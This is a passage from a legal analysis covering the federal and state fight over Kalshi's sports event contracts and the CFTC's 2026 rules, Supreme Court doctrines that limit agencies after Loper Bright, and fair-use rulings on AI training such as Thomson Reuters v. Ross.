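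The Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes Nevada and California, unanimously reached the opposite conclusion in August. It held that the contracts were sports wagers, not swaps, and upheld the decision to lift the injunction against Nevada. According to Kalshi's own lawyer, whom Sieroty quotes, the panel "relied heavily" on Regulation 40.11 and read it as a flat ban on gaming contracts. The judges knew that the CFTC was rewriting the regulation and wrote that their holding would apply until the agency changed it as proposed, which gave Kalshi a reason to return to court.

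Both appeals concerned a preliminary injunction, so the judges considered which side was likely to win and did not decide the whole case. But the dispute is almost entirely about what a statute means, so further evidence is unlikely to change many minds.

The Ninth Circuit ruled against Kalshi again in September, in a suit by two Native American tribes in California, the Blue Lake Rancheria and the Chicken Ranch Rancheria. The tribes based their claim on the Indian Gaming Regulatory Act, a 1988 federal law that allows sports betting on tribal land only if the tribe has made an agreement with the state. They argued that Kalshi broke this law whenever someone on their land bought a sports contract on a phone. The court held that the tribes were likely to succeed and that the Commodity Exchange Act had not displaced the 1988 law.

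Kalshi's main argument, that federal law overrides state law, does not help it in this case because both statutes are federal. Kalshi would have to persuade judges that Congress partly repealed the gambling law by passing the financial one, and courts rarely accept that unless Congress said so clearly. Even if Kalshi won completely against the states, the tribes' claim might survive.

### Governments in court

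The CFTC has sided with Kalshi and sued Illinois, Arizona, Connecticut, Wisconsin and Arkansas, asking courts to declare that the states may not regulate these contracts. A CFTC win against a state would help every exchange the agency licenses, while a win by Kalshi mainly protects Kalshi.

The agency relied on state gambling laws to ban Kalshi's election contracts in 2023, but by 2026 it was suing states for applying those laws to Kalshi and its competitors.

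The suits are in four circuits, so they could widen the disagreement between appeals courts. The suit against Arizona is particularly difficult because Arizona is in the Ninth Circuit, where trial judges would ordinarily have to follow the August ruling that sports contracts are not swaps.

On 2 September 2026, New Jersey filed a petition for certiorari, asking the Supreme Court to review the Third Circuit's decision. The justices can refuse without giving reasons. Kalshi's answer was due on 8 October, but the U.S. Supreme Court's docket, *Flaherty v. KalshiEX, LLC* (2026), records two extensions, which moved the deadline to 7 December. Meanwhile, Ohio filed a friend-of-the-court brief for itself, 38 other states and the District of Columbia, urging the court to take the case. The National Football League, the main casino trade association and a group of 145 tribes and tribal organisations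 also filed briefs.

The docket includes former senator Christopher Dodd, whose name is on the Dodd-Frank Act, and Gary Gensler, who chaired the CFTC when it adopted Regulation 40.11. The Dodd-Frank Act contains both the swap definition and the special rule.

### The CFTC returns to rulemaking

While the courts were dealing with these cases, the CFTC wrote and abandoned one set of rules and then wrote another. The first, proposed in May 2024, would have defined which contracts "involve" gaming and banned them all, along with the other categories on the special rule's list. The CFTC's *Event Contracts* (2024) gave the public until 9 July to comment. Its definition of gaming included betting on "a contest of others", the theory that Cobb rejected two months after the comment deadline, and its examples included elections, awards and sports.

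Her ruling was a serious problem for the part of the proposal on elections but not for the part on sports. The agency could have dropped the part on elections, finished the rest and barred sports contracts before the market had a million customers. Instead it left the proposal unfinished for more than a year.

In February 2026 the agency withdrew the proposal. The CFTC (2026) quoted its chairman, Michael Selig, as calling it a "frolic into merit regulation", meaning that the agency had been judging whether products were worthwhile instead of whether they were lawful. His complaint is a little unfair, because Congress told the CFTC to consider the public interest when it reviews contracts on the list, and that is a judgement of merit. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the agency also wanted to reconsider in light of the states' actions and the litigation over its exclusive jurisdiction.

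The new rulemaking took about nine months, compared with the Cato Institute's median of 401 days. In March the CFTC published *Prediction Markets*, a general call for comments on which contracts it might prohibit and how the existing rules for exchanges should apply to prediction markets. Comments were open until 30 April. The agency proposed a rule on 10 June, took comments until 27 July and approved the final version on 4 December. An agency with clear aims and White House support can evidently write a rule in less time than it takes to litigate an appeal.

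### The October measures

On 9 October the CFTC issued one rule and proposed another. The first excludes bets with licensed sportsbooks and casinos from the definition of a swap. It took effect on 19 October, when the Federal Register published it (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Swap Carve-Out for Licensed Sportsbooks Takes Effect*). The second would write event contracts, including those on sports, into the definition. According to Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*, its aim is to affirm that states have no authority over the markets.

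Together, the two measures would mean that a $20 bet on the Eagles is not a swap if the customer places it with a licensed sportsbook, but a $20 contract on the same game is a swap if she buys it on Kalshi. This would avoid the awkward conclusion that every sportsbook is breaking federal law. But the distinction depends on who is selling, and the states can argue that Congress defined swaps by the contract and the event.

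The attorneys general of 43 states and the District of Columbia objected in November, asking the agency to withdraw the second measure and widen the exclusion for gambling in the first (Tupikova, 2026, *State Attorneys General Urge CFTC to Withdraw Swap Rule*). A wide enough exclusion would put sports contracts back under state law. With 43 states taking part, the objectors must include both Republicans and Democrats, although the Republican administration strongly supports the industry.

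They have good reason to worry about the second measure. While the final rule of December concerns which contracts an exchange may list, the swap proposal concerns whether the states have any say at all, and a federal agency would be deciding that in its own favour. Judges may not have to accept its decision, and they have had more freedom to disagree since the end of deference to agencies.

### What the December rule does

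The final rule drops the flat ban in Regulation 40.11. The CFTC will first ask whether a contract involves an activity on the special rule's list. If it does, the agency will use factors in a new appendix to decide whether the contract is contrary to the public interest. This two-step test is closer to the wording of the statute.

The agency now agrees with Cobb on the meaning of "involve". Gayed reports that under the final text, a contract involves an activity only when an event in that activity determines how the contract settles. Katten's *Game Plan or Game Changer*, a law firm's account of the June proposal, explains that the act of trading does not count. The agency had argued in Cobb's court that it did.

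The CFTC's new test is probably narrower than Cobb's. On her reading, a contract on weapons sales could involve war and so be subject to review. But a sale of weapons is arguably not something that happens in a war, so the contract may escape review under the CFTC's test.

"Gaming" also keeps roughly the scope that Cobb gave it. Sports contracts count as gaming and face a public interest review. Election contracts should not, because they settle on who wins office, which is not a game. Sieroty says a contract on slot machines or a casino table game would be prohibited.

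The treatment of sports contracts matters most for business. Kalshi's lawyer William Havemann summarised it in a letter to the Ninth Circuit that Sieroty quotes. Many sports contracts are "unlikely to be found to be contrary to the public interest". These include contracts on the overall results of professional and college events, if the outcome is objective and the exchange monitors trading, bans certain traders and works with the leagues. But the agency finds against contracts on injuries, referees' decisions, fights, school sports and single actions by particular players.

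So a contract on whether the Eagles win will probably be allowed, and one on whether their quarterback's next pass is incomplete probably will not. The distinction seems to depend on how easily one person could fix the result. A quarterback can throw one bad pass for money without anyone noticing, but losing a game on purpose is harder. A lawyer for the largest exchange had an incentive to stress the favourable parts of the rule, but he also described the unfavourable ones. The rule will remove some products that sportsbooks sell.

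The CFTC also did work that courts could not have done. In February its enforcement staff issued an advisory on prediction markets after an exchange had closed two insider trading cases against its own members. A November rule, covered in Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts* (2026), set up a separate system for reporting trading data on certain event contracts whose traders put up the full stake in advance. On 3 December, the day before the final rule, the agency proposed 226 pages of protections for ordinary customers that would restrict advertising, "risk-free" bonuses, payments to influencers who do not disclose them, bookmaker-style odds and the use of credit cards.

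Those are the concerns of a gambling regulator, and many state regulators already have rules on them. Gayed partly attributes a fall of about 4 per cent in the shares of Robinhood, a brokerage that sells event contracts, to the likely cost of the proposed marketing limits. None of these protections applies yet, and the agency could still weaken them.

### Kalshi asks the justices to wait

Kalshi started citing the December rule within days. In his letter, Havemann told the Ninth Circuit that the rule makes the panel's reading of Regulation 40.11 "moot". He asked the judges to hold back their mandate, the formal order that puts an appeals ruling into effect, while Kalshi petitions the Supreme Court.

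His argument addresses only half of the August ruling. The panel said its holding would last until the CFTC amended the regulation, and the CFTC has now approved an amendment, which will take effect 60 days after publication, in February 2027 at the earliest. But the panel also held that sports contracts are not swaps. The amendment governs which swaps an exchange may list, so it does not make sports contracts swaps. The October proposal would, but it is not final.

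On 7 December Kalshi answered New Jersey's petition. It accepted that the appeals courts disagree (ReadWrite, *Kalshi concedes circuit split but asks Supreme Court to wait*, 2026), which would have been hard to deny because a third appeals court had ruled by November. But it asked the justices not to take the case yet, so that the lower courts could consider the new rules first (Yang, *Kalshi Asks Supreme Court to Delay Review of Prediction Markets Case*).

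The two filings are in some tension. In the Ninth Circuit, Havemann wrote that the final rule shows how substantial the questions in Kalshi's coming petition are. In the other filing, Kalshi cites the same rule as a reason for the Supreme Court not to take up those questions yet. The positions make more sense as tactics, since Kalshi won in the Third Circuit and wants to keep that ruling, but lost in the Ninth and wants to delay the consequences. Both requests would let it keep trading while the CFTC finishes the swap rule.

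There is also a reasonable case for waiting, since the Supreme Court prefers to hear from lower courts first and neither the Third nor the Ninth Circuit had the final rule before it. But the rule does not change the words of the statute, and during the delay the states would be unable to enforce their laws in some places and would be fighting the CFTC in others.

The delay would also make the market harder to undo. Cobb's 2024 ruling removed one obstacle, for election contracts only. The CFTC then left sports contracts alone while the market gained millions of accounts and billions of dollars, and wrote rules that accept most of the market as it stood. Kalshi built the market before anyone had decided who should regulate it, and it can now cite a federal rule that treats the market as legitimate, although it did not write that rule and will lose some business to the limits on single-player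 contracts.

The justices could decide early in 2027 whether to take New Jersey's case. They sometimes ask the federal government for its opinion first, which can add several months, and the government has already taken a side in this dispute.

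## Which legal doctrines limit what agencies can do about a new technology?

Whether the CFTC's new definition of a swap will hold against the states depends largely on how much weight judges give to an agency's reading of its own statute. For 40 years they had to give it a great deal, but the Supreme Court changed that in June 2024. Other rulings since 2022 have affected which questions an agency may decide, who can sue it, how it can punish and who can fire its leaders. Most of these cases were about old industries, such as fishing and coal power, but they matter a lot for new products because an agency that wants to regulate something like a sleep headband has to find its power in words that Congress wrote about something else.

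### From a reasonable reading to the best one

The old approach came from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). The Clean Air Act required a permit to build or modify a "stationary source" of pollution, but Congress had not specified whether that meant a whole factory or each piece of equipment in it. Under President Reagan, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let states treat everything on a site as one source, so a factory could add a dirtier boiler without a permit if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. An environmental group challenged this policy in court and lost.

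In *Chevron*, the justices told judges to start with the ordinary methods of reading a statute. If those showed that Congress had settled the question, the agency had to obey. If the statute was silent or unclear, the judge had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even one she would not have chosen. Under this test, the headband agency would have had a good chance of defending a decision that "household devices" include gadgets people wear on trains. From 2005 an agency could replace a court's earlier reading with its own, unless the court had held that the statute was clear.

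The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a case about who pays for observers on herring boats. A 1976 law lets the government put observers on fishing boats to collect data. Congress required owners to pay for them in three groups of vessels, but included no such requirement for Atlantic herring. In 2020 the fisheries agency made herring boats hire their own observers on some trips, at up to $710 a day, which it thought could cut an owner's annual returns by as much as a fifth. The D.C. Circuit found the law unclear and deferred to the agency.

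Six justices overruled *Chevron*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the APA requires courts to decide "all relevant questions of law", and that even an unclear statute has one best meaning, which judges must find for themselves. A reading that is "not the best", he wrote, is "not permissible". He rejected the idea that Congress intends to leave the choice to an agency whenever it writes unclearly, because much unclear drafting is accidental. He thought judges had the least reason to defer on questions about the scope of the agency's own power.

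Rulings that upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron* remain good precedents. Because *Loper Bright* interprets the APA, an ordinary statute, Congress could in principle restore deference. But Roberts included enough constitutional history in the opinion that someone would challenge the attempt.

Courts can still reach the same result without deferring to an agency. In July 2025 a federal judge in Rhode Island reread the fisheries law without deference and again upheld the observer rule, ruling against some of the boat owners who had won at the Supreme Court.

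The end of court deference to agencies' legal interpretations made a bigger difference to internet access. Under a 1996 law, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can impose heavy duties on a "telecommunications service" but not on an "information service", and home broadband barely existed when Congress wrote those terms. The FCC classified broadband as a telecommunications service in 2015, reversed that in 2017 and restored it in 2024. Appeals judges deferred to the agency in 2016 and again in 2019, although it had reversed itself in between. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit interpreted the law itself, held that broadband is an information service and struck down the FCC's net neutrality rules, which had barred providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. A future FCC cannot easily reclassify broadband unless Congress changes the law.

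Roberts had criticised *Chevron* for encouraging such reversals, but broadband was unusual. Vanderbilt Law School's *The Myth of Regulatory Whiplash* describes a study by Lisa Schultz Bressman and Kevin Stack, which found that agencies rarely reversed their reading of a statute after the D.C. Circuit had upheld it.

### What expertise still counts for

Judges can still give weight to an agency's views. The main precedent is *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), in which workers at a meat-packing plant wanted overtime pay for nights they spent on call in the company's fire hall. A federal official had published his views on when waiting counts as work. The Supreme Court said that such views have "power to persuade, if lacking power to control", and that their weight depends on how thorough and well reasoned they are and how consistent the agency has been.

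An agency's expertise helps more with some questions than others. The headband agency's engineers know at what current skin begins to burn, and a judge would be foolish to ignore them on that. But they know no more than the judge about whether a headband that people wear on trains is a household device.

An agency has much more freedom when Congress has deliberately left it a choice. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court gave the examples of a statute that tells an agency to define a term and one that uses a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The judge then enforces the limits of that choice and checks that the agency's decision was reasoned. If Congress told the agency to prevent "unreasonable" risks from household devices, a judge would probably uphold the two-milliamp limit, but she would still decide for herself whether the headband is a household device.

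### Have agencies started losing?

The best evidence from the *Chevron* years is *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Barnett and Walker, 2017), which covers 1,558 agency interpretations that federal appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013 in opinions citing *Chevron*. The courts upheld 71 per cent of the interpretations and applied deference to 77 per cent. Agencies won nearly 25 percentage points more often when the courts applied deference, which works out at win rates of roughly 77 per cent with deference and a little over half without it.

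The gap probably overstates the effect of deference, because judges chose when to apply it, and a judge who already found the agency convincing had little reason not to apply it.

*Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) covers 91 lower-court cases from the first 14 months after *Loper Bright*. Agencies won 52, or 57 per cent. A win meant the court agreed with the agency's reading of the statute, even if it struck down the rule for some other reason. The results varied greatly with how the court approached the question.

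| How the court resolved the question | Cases | Agency won |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier precedent already covered it | 5 | 5 (100%) |
| The statute was clear | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| Congress had given the agency discretion | 18 | 16 (89%) |
| The statute was unclear, and the judge chose the best reading | 49 | 27 (55%) |
| All | 91 | 52 (57%) |

Judges applied the *Skidmore* factors to only 15 of the 49 unclear statutes, and agencies won eight of those cases. Respect for agency expertise therefore made no visible difference, though 15 cases are probably too few to show a modest effect.

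Goodwin and Holm advise agencies to argue that their statutes are unclear, because agencies do badly when judges find the statutes clear. I would be wary of this inference, because judges often call a text clear after they have already concluded that the agency misread it.

The drop from 71 to 57 per cent is also uncertain. With 91 cases, chance could move the figure by about ten points either way, and the newer sample, unlike Barnett and Walker's, includes trial courts. People also now bring challenges that they would once have thought hopeless. Justice Department lawyers, who defend agencies in court, have played down the change. One of them, Lindsay Clayton, called win rates "pretty consistent" in Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami*.

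Goodwin and Holm's organisation, the Center for Progressive Reform, favours strong regulation. *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), from the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which is on the other side, accepts the 57 per cent figure and welcomes it as a sign that judges are correcting agencies that had exceeded their statutes. The figure does not show which readings of the statutes were right, so it does not resolve the disagreement.

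The effect is clearer in individual cases. *Loper Bright in Action* (Office of Congressional Workplace Rights, 2025) describes the Restaurant Law Center's challenge to a Labor Department rule. The trial judge upheld the rule under *Chevron*, and the appeals court struck it down under *Loper Bright*.

### Large questions need clear words

Even before 2024, courts made an exception to deference for the biggest questions. In the 1990s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to regulate cigarettes under a law on drugs and medical devices, arguing that nicotine is a drug. The Supreme Court stopped it in 2000, reasoning that Congress would not have given the agency power over an industry of that size so indirectly. Congress gave the FDA power over tobacco in 2009, 13 years after the agency issued its rule.

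In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court turned this reasoning into a named rule, the major questions doctrine. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to base limits for existing power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". The agency had normally taken this to mean cleaner equipment at each plant, but in 2015 it set limits that the industry could meet only by moving generation from coal to gas, wind and solar power. Six justices held that an agency claiming power of such economic and political significance needs "clear congressional authorization", not just a plausible reading of a vague phrase. The section was little used and Congress had repeatedly declined to pass a similar scheme, which also counted against the EPA.

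In February 2026 the Court returned to the major questions doctrine in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. Six justices held that a 1977 emergency law, which lets the President "regulate" imports, does not let him impose tariffs. Only three of the six relied on the doctrine. The other three, the Court's more liberal justices, thought an ordinary reading of the law was enough. The doctrine therefore has less secure support than one might infer from the vote, and there is no firm test for when a question is major.

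The major questions doctrine can make a product harder to regulate as its use grows. A limit on headbands that 10,000 people wear is a routine safety rule. If the agency waits until 100 million people wear them and whole industries depend on them, the manufacturers can argue that the same limit now decides a major question, and the agency may need a new statute to impose it. If the agency acts early, however, it has little evidence of harm.

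### Old rules, fines and the power to delegate

*Corner Post v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2024) expanded who can challenge an old agency rule. A North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018 challenged a 2011 Federal Reserve rule on the fees shops pay when customers use debit cards. The government argued that the six-year limit on most suits against federal agencies had run out in 2017, before the truck stop opened. Six justices held that the six years begin when the rule first injures the person suing.

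A company can therefore challenge a rule issued long before the company was founded, unless the statute sets a different deadline, as some do. *Loper Bright* makes such a suit more attractive. The D.C. Circuit relied on *Chevron* to uphold the debit card rule in 2014, but its rulings do not bind judges in North Dakota, and one of them struck the rule down in August 2025. He suspended his decision for an appeal. Similarly, a headband company founded in 2040 could challenge a limit that had applied to the industry for a decade.

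*SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) limits agencies' power to impose fines without a jury trial. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused George Jarkesy of misleading investors in two hedge funds, tried him before its own officials and fined him and his firm $300,000. Six justices held that he had a right to a jury in federal court because the charge closely resembled fraud, which juries have judged for centuries. They left in place a 1977 ruling that let officials fine employers for breaking workplace safety rules without a jury. A fine for selling a three-milliamp headband resembles the workplace case, but a fine for hiding the burn figures from customers resembles fraud, so the agency would probably have to go to court. Justice Sotomayor warned in dissent that Congress had passed more than 200 laws authorising civil penalties. The ruling most affects agencies that can only impose fines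 in-house.

The nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from giving away its power to legislate, but since 1935 the Court has upheld nearly any delegation that gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. In the case that could have hurt agencies most, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a conservative group challenged a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for rural areas, schools and poor households. Telecoms companies pay for the fund, and the FCC sets the amount. Six justices upheld the arrangement because Congress had told the agency whom to help and had limited the charge to what is "sufficient" for the purpose. Congress can still write a broad law about a new technology and leave the details to an agency, if it states the delegation plainly.

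### Who can fire the commissioners?

Congress designed the CFTC and some other agencies to be partly independent of the President. These agencies usually have several commissioners from both parties, who serve fixed terms. A 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, let Congress bar the President from firing commissioners over policy disagreements.

In 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The law allowed him to dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Mayer Brown (2026) notes that he claimed none of these. Slaughter won in the trial court, but on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. According to Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency*, Roberts held that if an agency exercises executive power, Congress may not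 protect its heads from dismissal at will.

Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Roberts named the Federal Reserve as an office without such power. Critics in *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) expect the ruling to reach the commissions that regulate energy and nuclear safety. It surely also reaches the CFTC, which writes binding rules and prosecutes violations.

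The legal change is small for the CFTC. The Commodity Exchange Act gives commissioners five-year terms and lets no party hold more than three of the five seats, but it never expressly limited the President's power to fire commissioners, though lawyers had mostly assumed they had some protection. The agency's independence was also weak in practice. It dropped its appeal against Kalshi within months of a change of president, a year before the *Slaughter* ruling, and when Michael Selig became chairman in December 2025, the other four seats were empty.

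Weil, a law firm, suggests that protection from dismissal may have given commissioners from the party out of power a voice. Kalshi's case shows why that voice was useful. Mersinger, then in the minority, wrote in 2023 that the CFTC should have made a general rule, and an appeals court made the same point a year later. A commission with only one member has no dissents for judges or journalists to read.

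The ruling is also in tension with *Loper Bright* (2024). In her dissent, Justice Elena Kagan defended deference partly because agencies answer to a President whom voters can remove, while judges do not. Agencies now answer to the President more directly than they have for 90 years, but they have lost the deference that she argued this accountability helped justify. If their positions change with each President, they will also fare worse on *Skidmore*'s consistency factor.

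### How should a judge treat the CFTC's reading of "swap"?

The CFTC's October proposal would define sports contracts on licensed exchanges as swaps. Suppose a state orders Kalshi to stop offering these contracts, and the case reaches a judge whose circuit has not ruled on the question. She can give the proposal very little weight until the CFTC makes it final, which might happen in 2027. In August, the Ninth Circuit largely declined to consider the CFTC's other pending rule because it was not final, according to Freshfields.

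A judge may interpret the word "swap" herself even if nobody has sued the CFTC. The Ninth Circuit held that Nevada needed no claim under the APA because the state was not challenging any CFTC action. That reasoning weakens once the CFTC issues a final rule, so a careful state would sue the agency too.

Under *Chevron*, the CFTC could have defended its reading of "swap" fairly easily. The definition covers events "associated with" a potential financial consequence, and two appeals courts have read it in opposite ways, which is good evidence that it is unclear. The CFTC's reading is at least reasonable, and in 2013 the Supreme Court held that deference extended to an agency's view of its own jurisdiction. The states' best reply would have been that deference on the word "swap" does not decide whether Congress meant to displace their gambling laws.

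After *Loper Bright*, a judge begins with the statute's text and context and asks whether Congress gave the agency a choice. The CFTC has a serious argument that Congress did, because section 712(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act directs the CFTC and the SEC to "further define" the term "swap". That sounds like the express delegation Chief Justice Roberts described in the case. Cleary Gottlieb's *Prediction Markets for Those Who Don't Predict (and Those Who Do)* (2026) notes that the two agencies jointly asked in June for comments on further defining the term.

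The argument for excluding casino bets from the definition of "swap" has weaknesses. Congress told the CFTC and SEC to further define the term jointly, so a definition from the CFTC alone would be vulnerable. "Further define" also suggests filling in a definition, not changing its boundaries. The CFTC could cite 2012 as precedent, when the two agencies jointly left ordinary insurance and many consumer transactions out of the definition. But a judge would want to see where the statute allows the definition to depend on who sells the bet.

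If a judge finds no delegation, she turns to *Skidmore*, which gives an agency's view more weight when its reasoning is thorough. A rule that answers thousands of comments would be thorough. Before the proposal, the agency had offered judges very little. In one order in this litigation, reproduced in the *2026 Membership Book*, a judge complained that he had seen "no agency fact finding or reasoned interpretation" on whether the contracts were swaps.

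The CFTC's record on consistency is mixed. In March the CFTC (2026) wrote that contracts on prediction markets "may fall within" the definition, and by October it was proposing that they do. Its bigger reversal, from trying to ban gaming contracts to protecting them, was about whether to allow the contracts, not whether it had jurisdiction over them. Even when it wanted them banned, it did not call them ordinary gambling outside that jurisdiction. The states will cite the reversal anyway, and a fair judge should discount it somewhat.

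The agency's expertise helps it somewhat on factual questions, such as whether hotels or broadcasters use sports contracts to hedge, but not on whether Congress meant to displace state gambling law.

The major questions doctrine is the largest obstacle to the CFTC's claim of sole authority over prediction markets. The claim covers a market of nearly $19 billion a month in a field that states have long controlled, and 43 state attorneys general object. The Ninth Circuit has already reasoned in this way, declining to read unclear text as making a "radical or fundamental change", a phrase that also appears in *West Virginia* (passage quoted in Turtle Talk's *Ninth Circuit holds that Kalshi unlikely to succeed on claim*, 2026). Kalshi can answer that Congress itself wrote the broad definition and the words "exclusive jurisdiction", and that the CFTC has regulated event contracts for decades.

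A judge following *Loper Bright* should therefore treat the rule as useful evidence and still reach her own view. The rule might tip her towards Kalshi if she finds the two sides evenly matched, but it should not lead her to accept a reading she thinks is wrong. It would carry less weight in the Ninth Circuit, because an agency can no longer displace a court's reading of an unclear statute by issuing a new one. Kalshi would have to argue that the August ruling was only a preliminary view, or rely on a separate branch of the swap definition, which covers contracts "commonly known to the trade" as swaps. Katten's *Sports Bets or Swaps* points out that the panel did not consider that branch.

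### Congress or the judges?

Supporters of these rulings think they return decisions to elected legislators. In *Loper Bright*, Roberts wrote that judges only interpret, and that Congress can revise a statute if it dislikes the result. Congress eventually did so after the tobacco ruling. Legislators can also avoid the problem by adding words such as "as the Commission shall define". In Goodwin and Holm's count, agencies won nearly all the cases involving such wording.

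Kagan replied that Congress knows it cannot write complete statutes and would rather have experts fill the gaps. She gave the example of the Endangered Species Act, which protects "distinct" populations of animals. Whether Washington State's western gray squirrels are distinct from others, she argued, depends more on biology than on the word's dictionary meaning. She accused the majority of making itself "the country's administrative czar". Jody Freeman, quoted by the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program (2024), expects the Court to make "a lot of policy calls". Roberts answered that the parties and outside experts explain technical matters to judges, who handled such cases before 1984.

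Judges' politics seem to affect how agencies fare in court. According to Bloomberg Law's *Growing Judicial Polarization Complicates NLRB's Court Tests*, the federal labour board won 62 per cent of its cases before appeals panels made up entirely of Republican appointees, nearly 30 per cent below its rate before all-Democratic panels. The gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that every statute has one best meaning that any careful judge will find, though it does not prove that judges vote their preferences. *Chevron* deference would have reduced the effect of such differences but not removed it.

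Whether these doctrines favor Congress or judges depends on the age of the statute. When Congress writes a new law, it can keep control by being explicit. If the law already exists, judges have the last word on what it means unless Congress passes a new one. Agencies mostly apply existing statutes to new technology, so in practice much of the power has gone to judges. The dispute over sports contracts, for example, concerns words that Congress wrote in 2010 and is now close to the Supreme Court.

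The doctrines can also help people who oppose looser rules. *Chevron* upheld a Reagan-era reading that loosened pollution controls, and an environmental group might well have won that case under *Loper Bright*. The end of deference now helps opponents of the CFTC's swap rule, which would free exchanges from state gambling laws. An agency that repeals a rule must also give reasons and stay within its statute.

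These rulings don't restrain state legislatures in the same way. *Loper Bright* interprets the APA, which governs federal agencies, and the major questions doctrine concerns power that Congress has delegated. Wisconsin could cap headbands at two milliamps without authority from a federal statute, as long as the cap was constitutional and no federal law displaced it. The doctrines also don't stop a state judge from deciding that a headband's app is a "product" under the common law, which judges develop case by case. The man with the burned forehead can therefore still sue even if a court strikes down a federal agency's rule.

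## What rules have copyright suits set for AI training?

Most of the AI copyright suits depend on fair use, the American defence that allows some copying without permission. Congress never gave an agency the power to decide that question, so the doctrines that limit agencies matter little in copyright. To train a language model, a company copies millions of books and articles and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts their text well. US law gives copyright owners the exclusive right to copy their works. The companies mostly admit the copying but argue that it is fair use.

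### Four factors and no regulator

Judges had been developing the fair use defence for more than a century when Congress wrote it into section 107 of the Copyright Act in 1976. Under that section, judges must consider the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copied work, the amount copied, and the effect on the work's market or value.

A critic who quotes two paragraphs of a novel to show how bad it is uses them for a new purpose, takes little of the book and does not replace it. If her review destroys the book's sales, that harm does not count, because copyright protects a work against copies that replace it, not against criticism. Much of the argument over AI is about which other lost sales count as harm under copyright law.

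On the purpose factor, judges ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it has a further purpose or a different character from the original. The Supreme Court made this harder to show in 2023, in a case about Andy Warhol's portraits of Prince. A copier whose use is commercial and has much the same purpose as the original will now probably lose on this factor without some other justification.

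No agency can turn these rulings into a general rule. Under Section 107, judges weigh the fair use factors "in any particular case", and the Copyright Office, part of the Library of Congress, can make regulations only for its own duties, such as registering works. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt some uses from the ban on breaking digital locks, but an exemption does not make the copying itself fair use.

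The Copyright Office can still give its opinion, and in May 2025 it published a "pre-publication" version of a report on generative AI training. It expected some training to be fair use and some not. Copying for research or analysis would usually qualify, but copying huge numbers of works to produce commercial material that competes with them would not, especially if the works came from pirate sites. The Office wanted the market for licences to develop without government intervention. Its most contested idea was market dilution, the theory that AI-written works can harm authors by flooding their market even if they copy nobody's sentences. The Office admitted that this was "uncharted territory". The day after publication, President Trump dismissed Shira Perlmutter, who headed the Office, and she sued to keep her post.

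Under *Skidmore*, judges may find the report persuasive but don't have to follow it. Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on generative AI within seven weeks of its release, and neither based his decision on it. One rejected market dilution, while the other accepted it based on his own reading of the statute and the Supreme Court's cases. The report has probably influenced plaintiffs' arguments more than judges' decisions.

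### Ross: training a rival

An earlier ruling concerned Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Its editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each court opinion. Ross Intelligence, a startup, built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from the opinions, which anyone may copy. Ross asked to license Westlaw's content, but Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor. Ross then bought about 25,000 training memos from a contractor, LegalEase. Each memo had a legal question and several passages from opinions, labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". The memos' drafters had turned thousands of Westlaw headnotes into questions.

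Bibas (2025), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, reversed his own 2023 decision to leave fair use to a jury. He compared 2,830 headnotes one by one with the questions and the opinions, and found that Ross had plainly copied 2,243 of them.

Ross lost on the purpose of its use because it was a commercial service that did much the same job as Westlaw. Its best argument was that it used the headnotes only in an intermediate step, turning them into numerical data that no customer saw. Courts had accepted a similar argument when a company copied Sega's code to make compatible games. Bibas answered that copying the code had been necessary to reach ideas that copyright does not protect, whereas Ross could have paid LegalEase to write questions without using Westlaw. Ross won on the nature of the work, because headnotes are less creative than novels, and on the amount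 used, because no headnote reached the public.

Bibas gave the most weight to the market factor, which also went against Ross. Ross meant to replace Westlaw, and it had failed to show that it did no harm to a potential market for headnotes as AI training data. Bibas thought it irrelevant whether Thomson Reuters had ever used the headnotes to train AI.

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld the ruling. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for three judges that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She called Ross's use "minimally transformative at best" (quoted in TechSpot, *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026).

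Critics dispute the ruling that copyright covers headnotes. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges misapplied merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect words when there are very few ways to express an idea. A summary of a legal holding is a fairly good candidate for merger, since an editor who strays far from the judge's language risks misstating the law. Bibas had replied that there are many ways to express a point of law.

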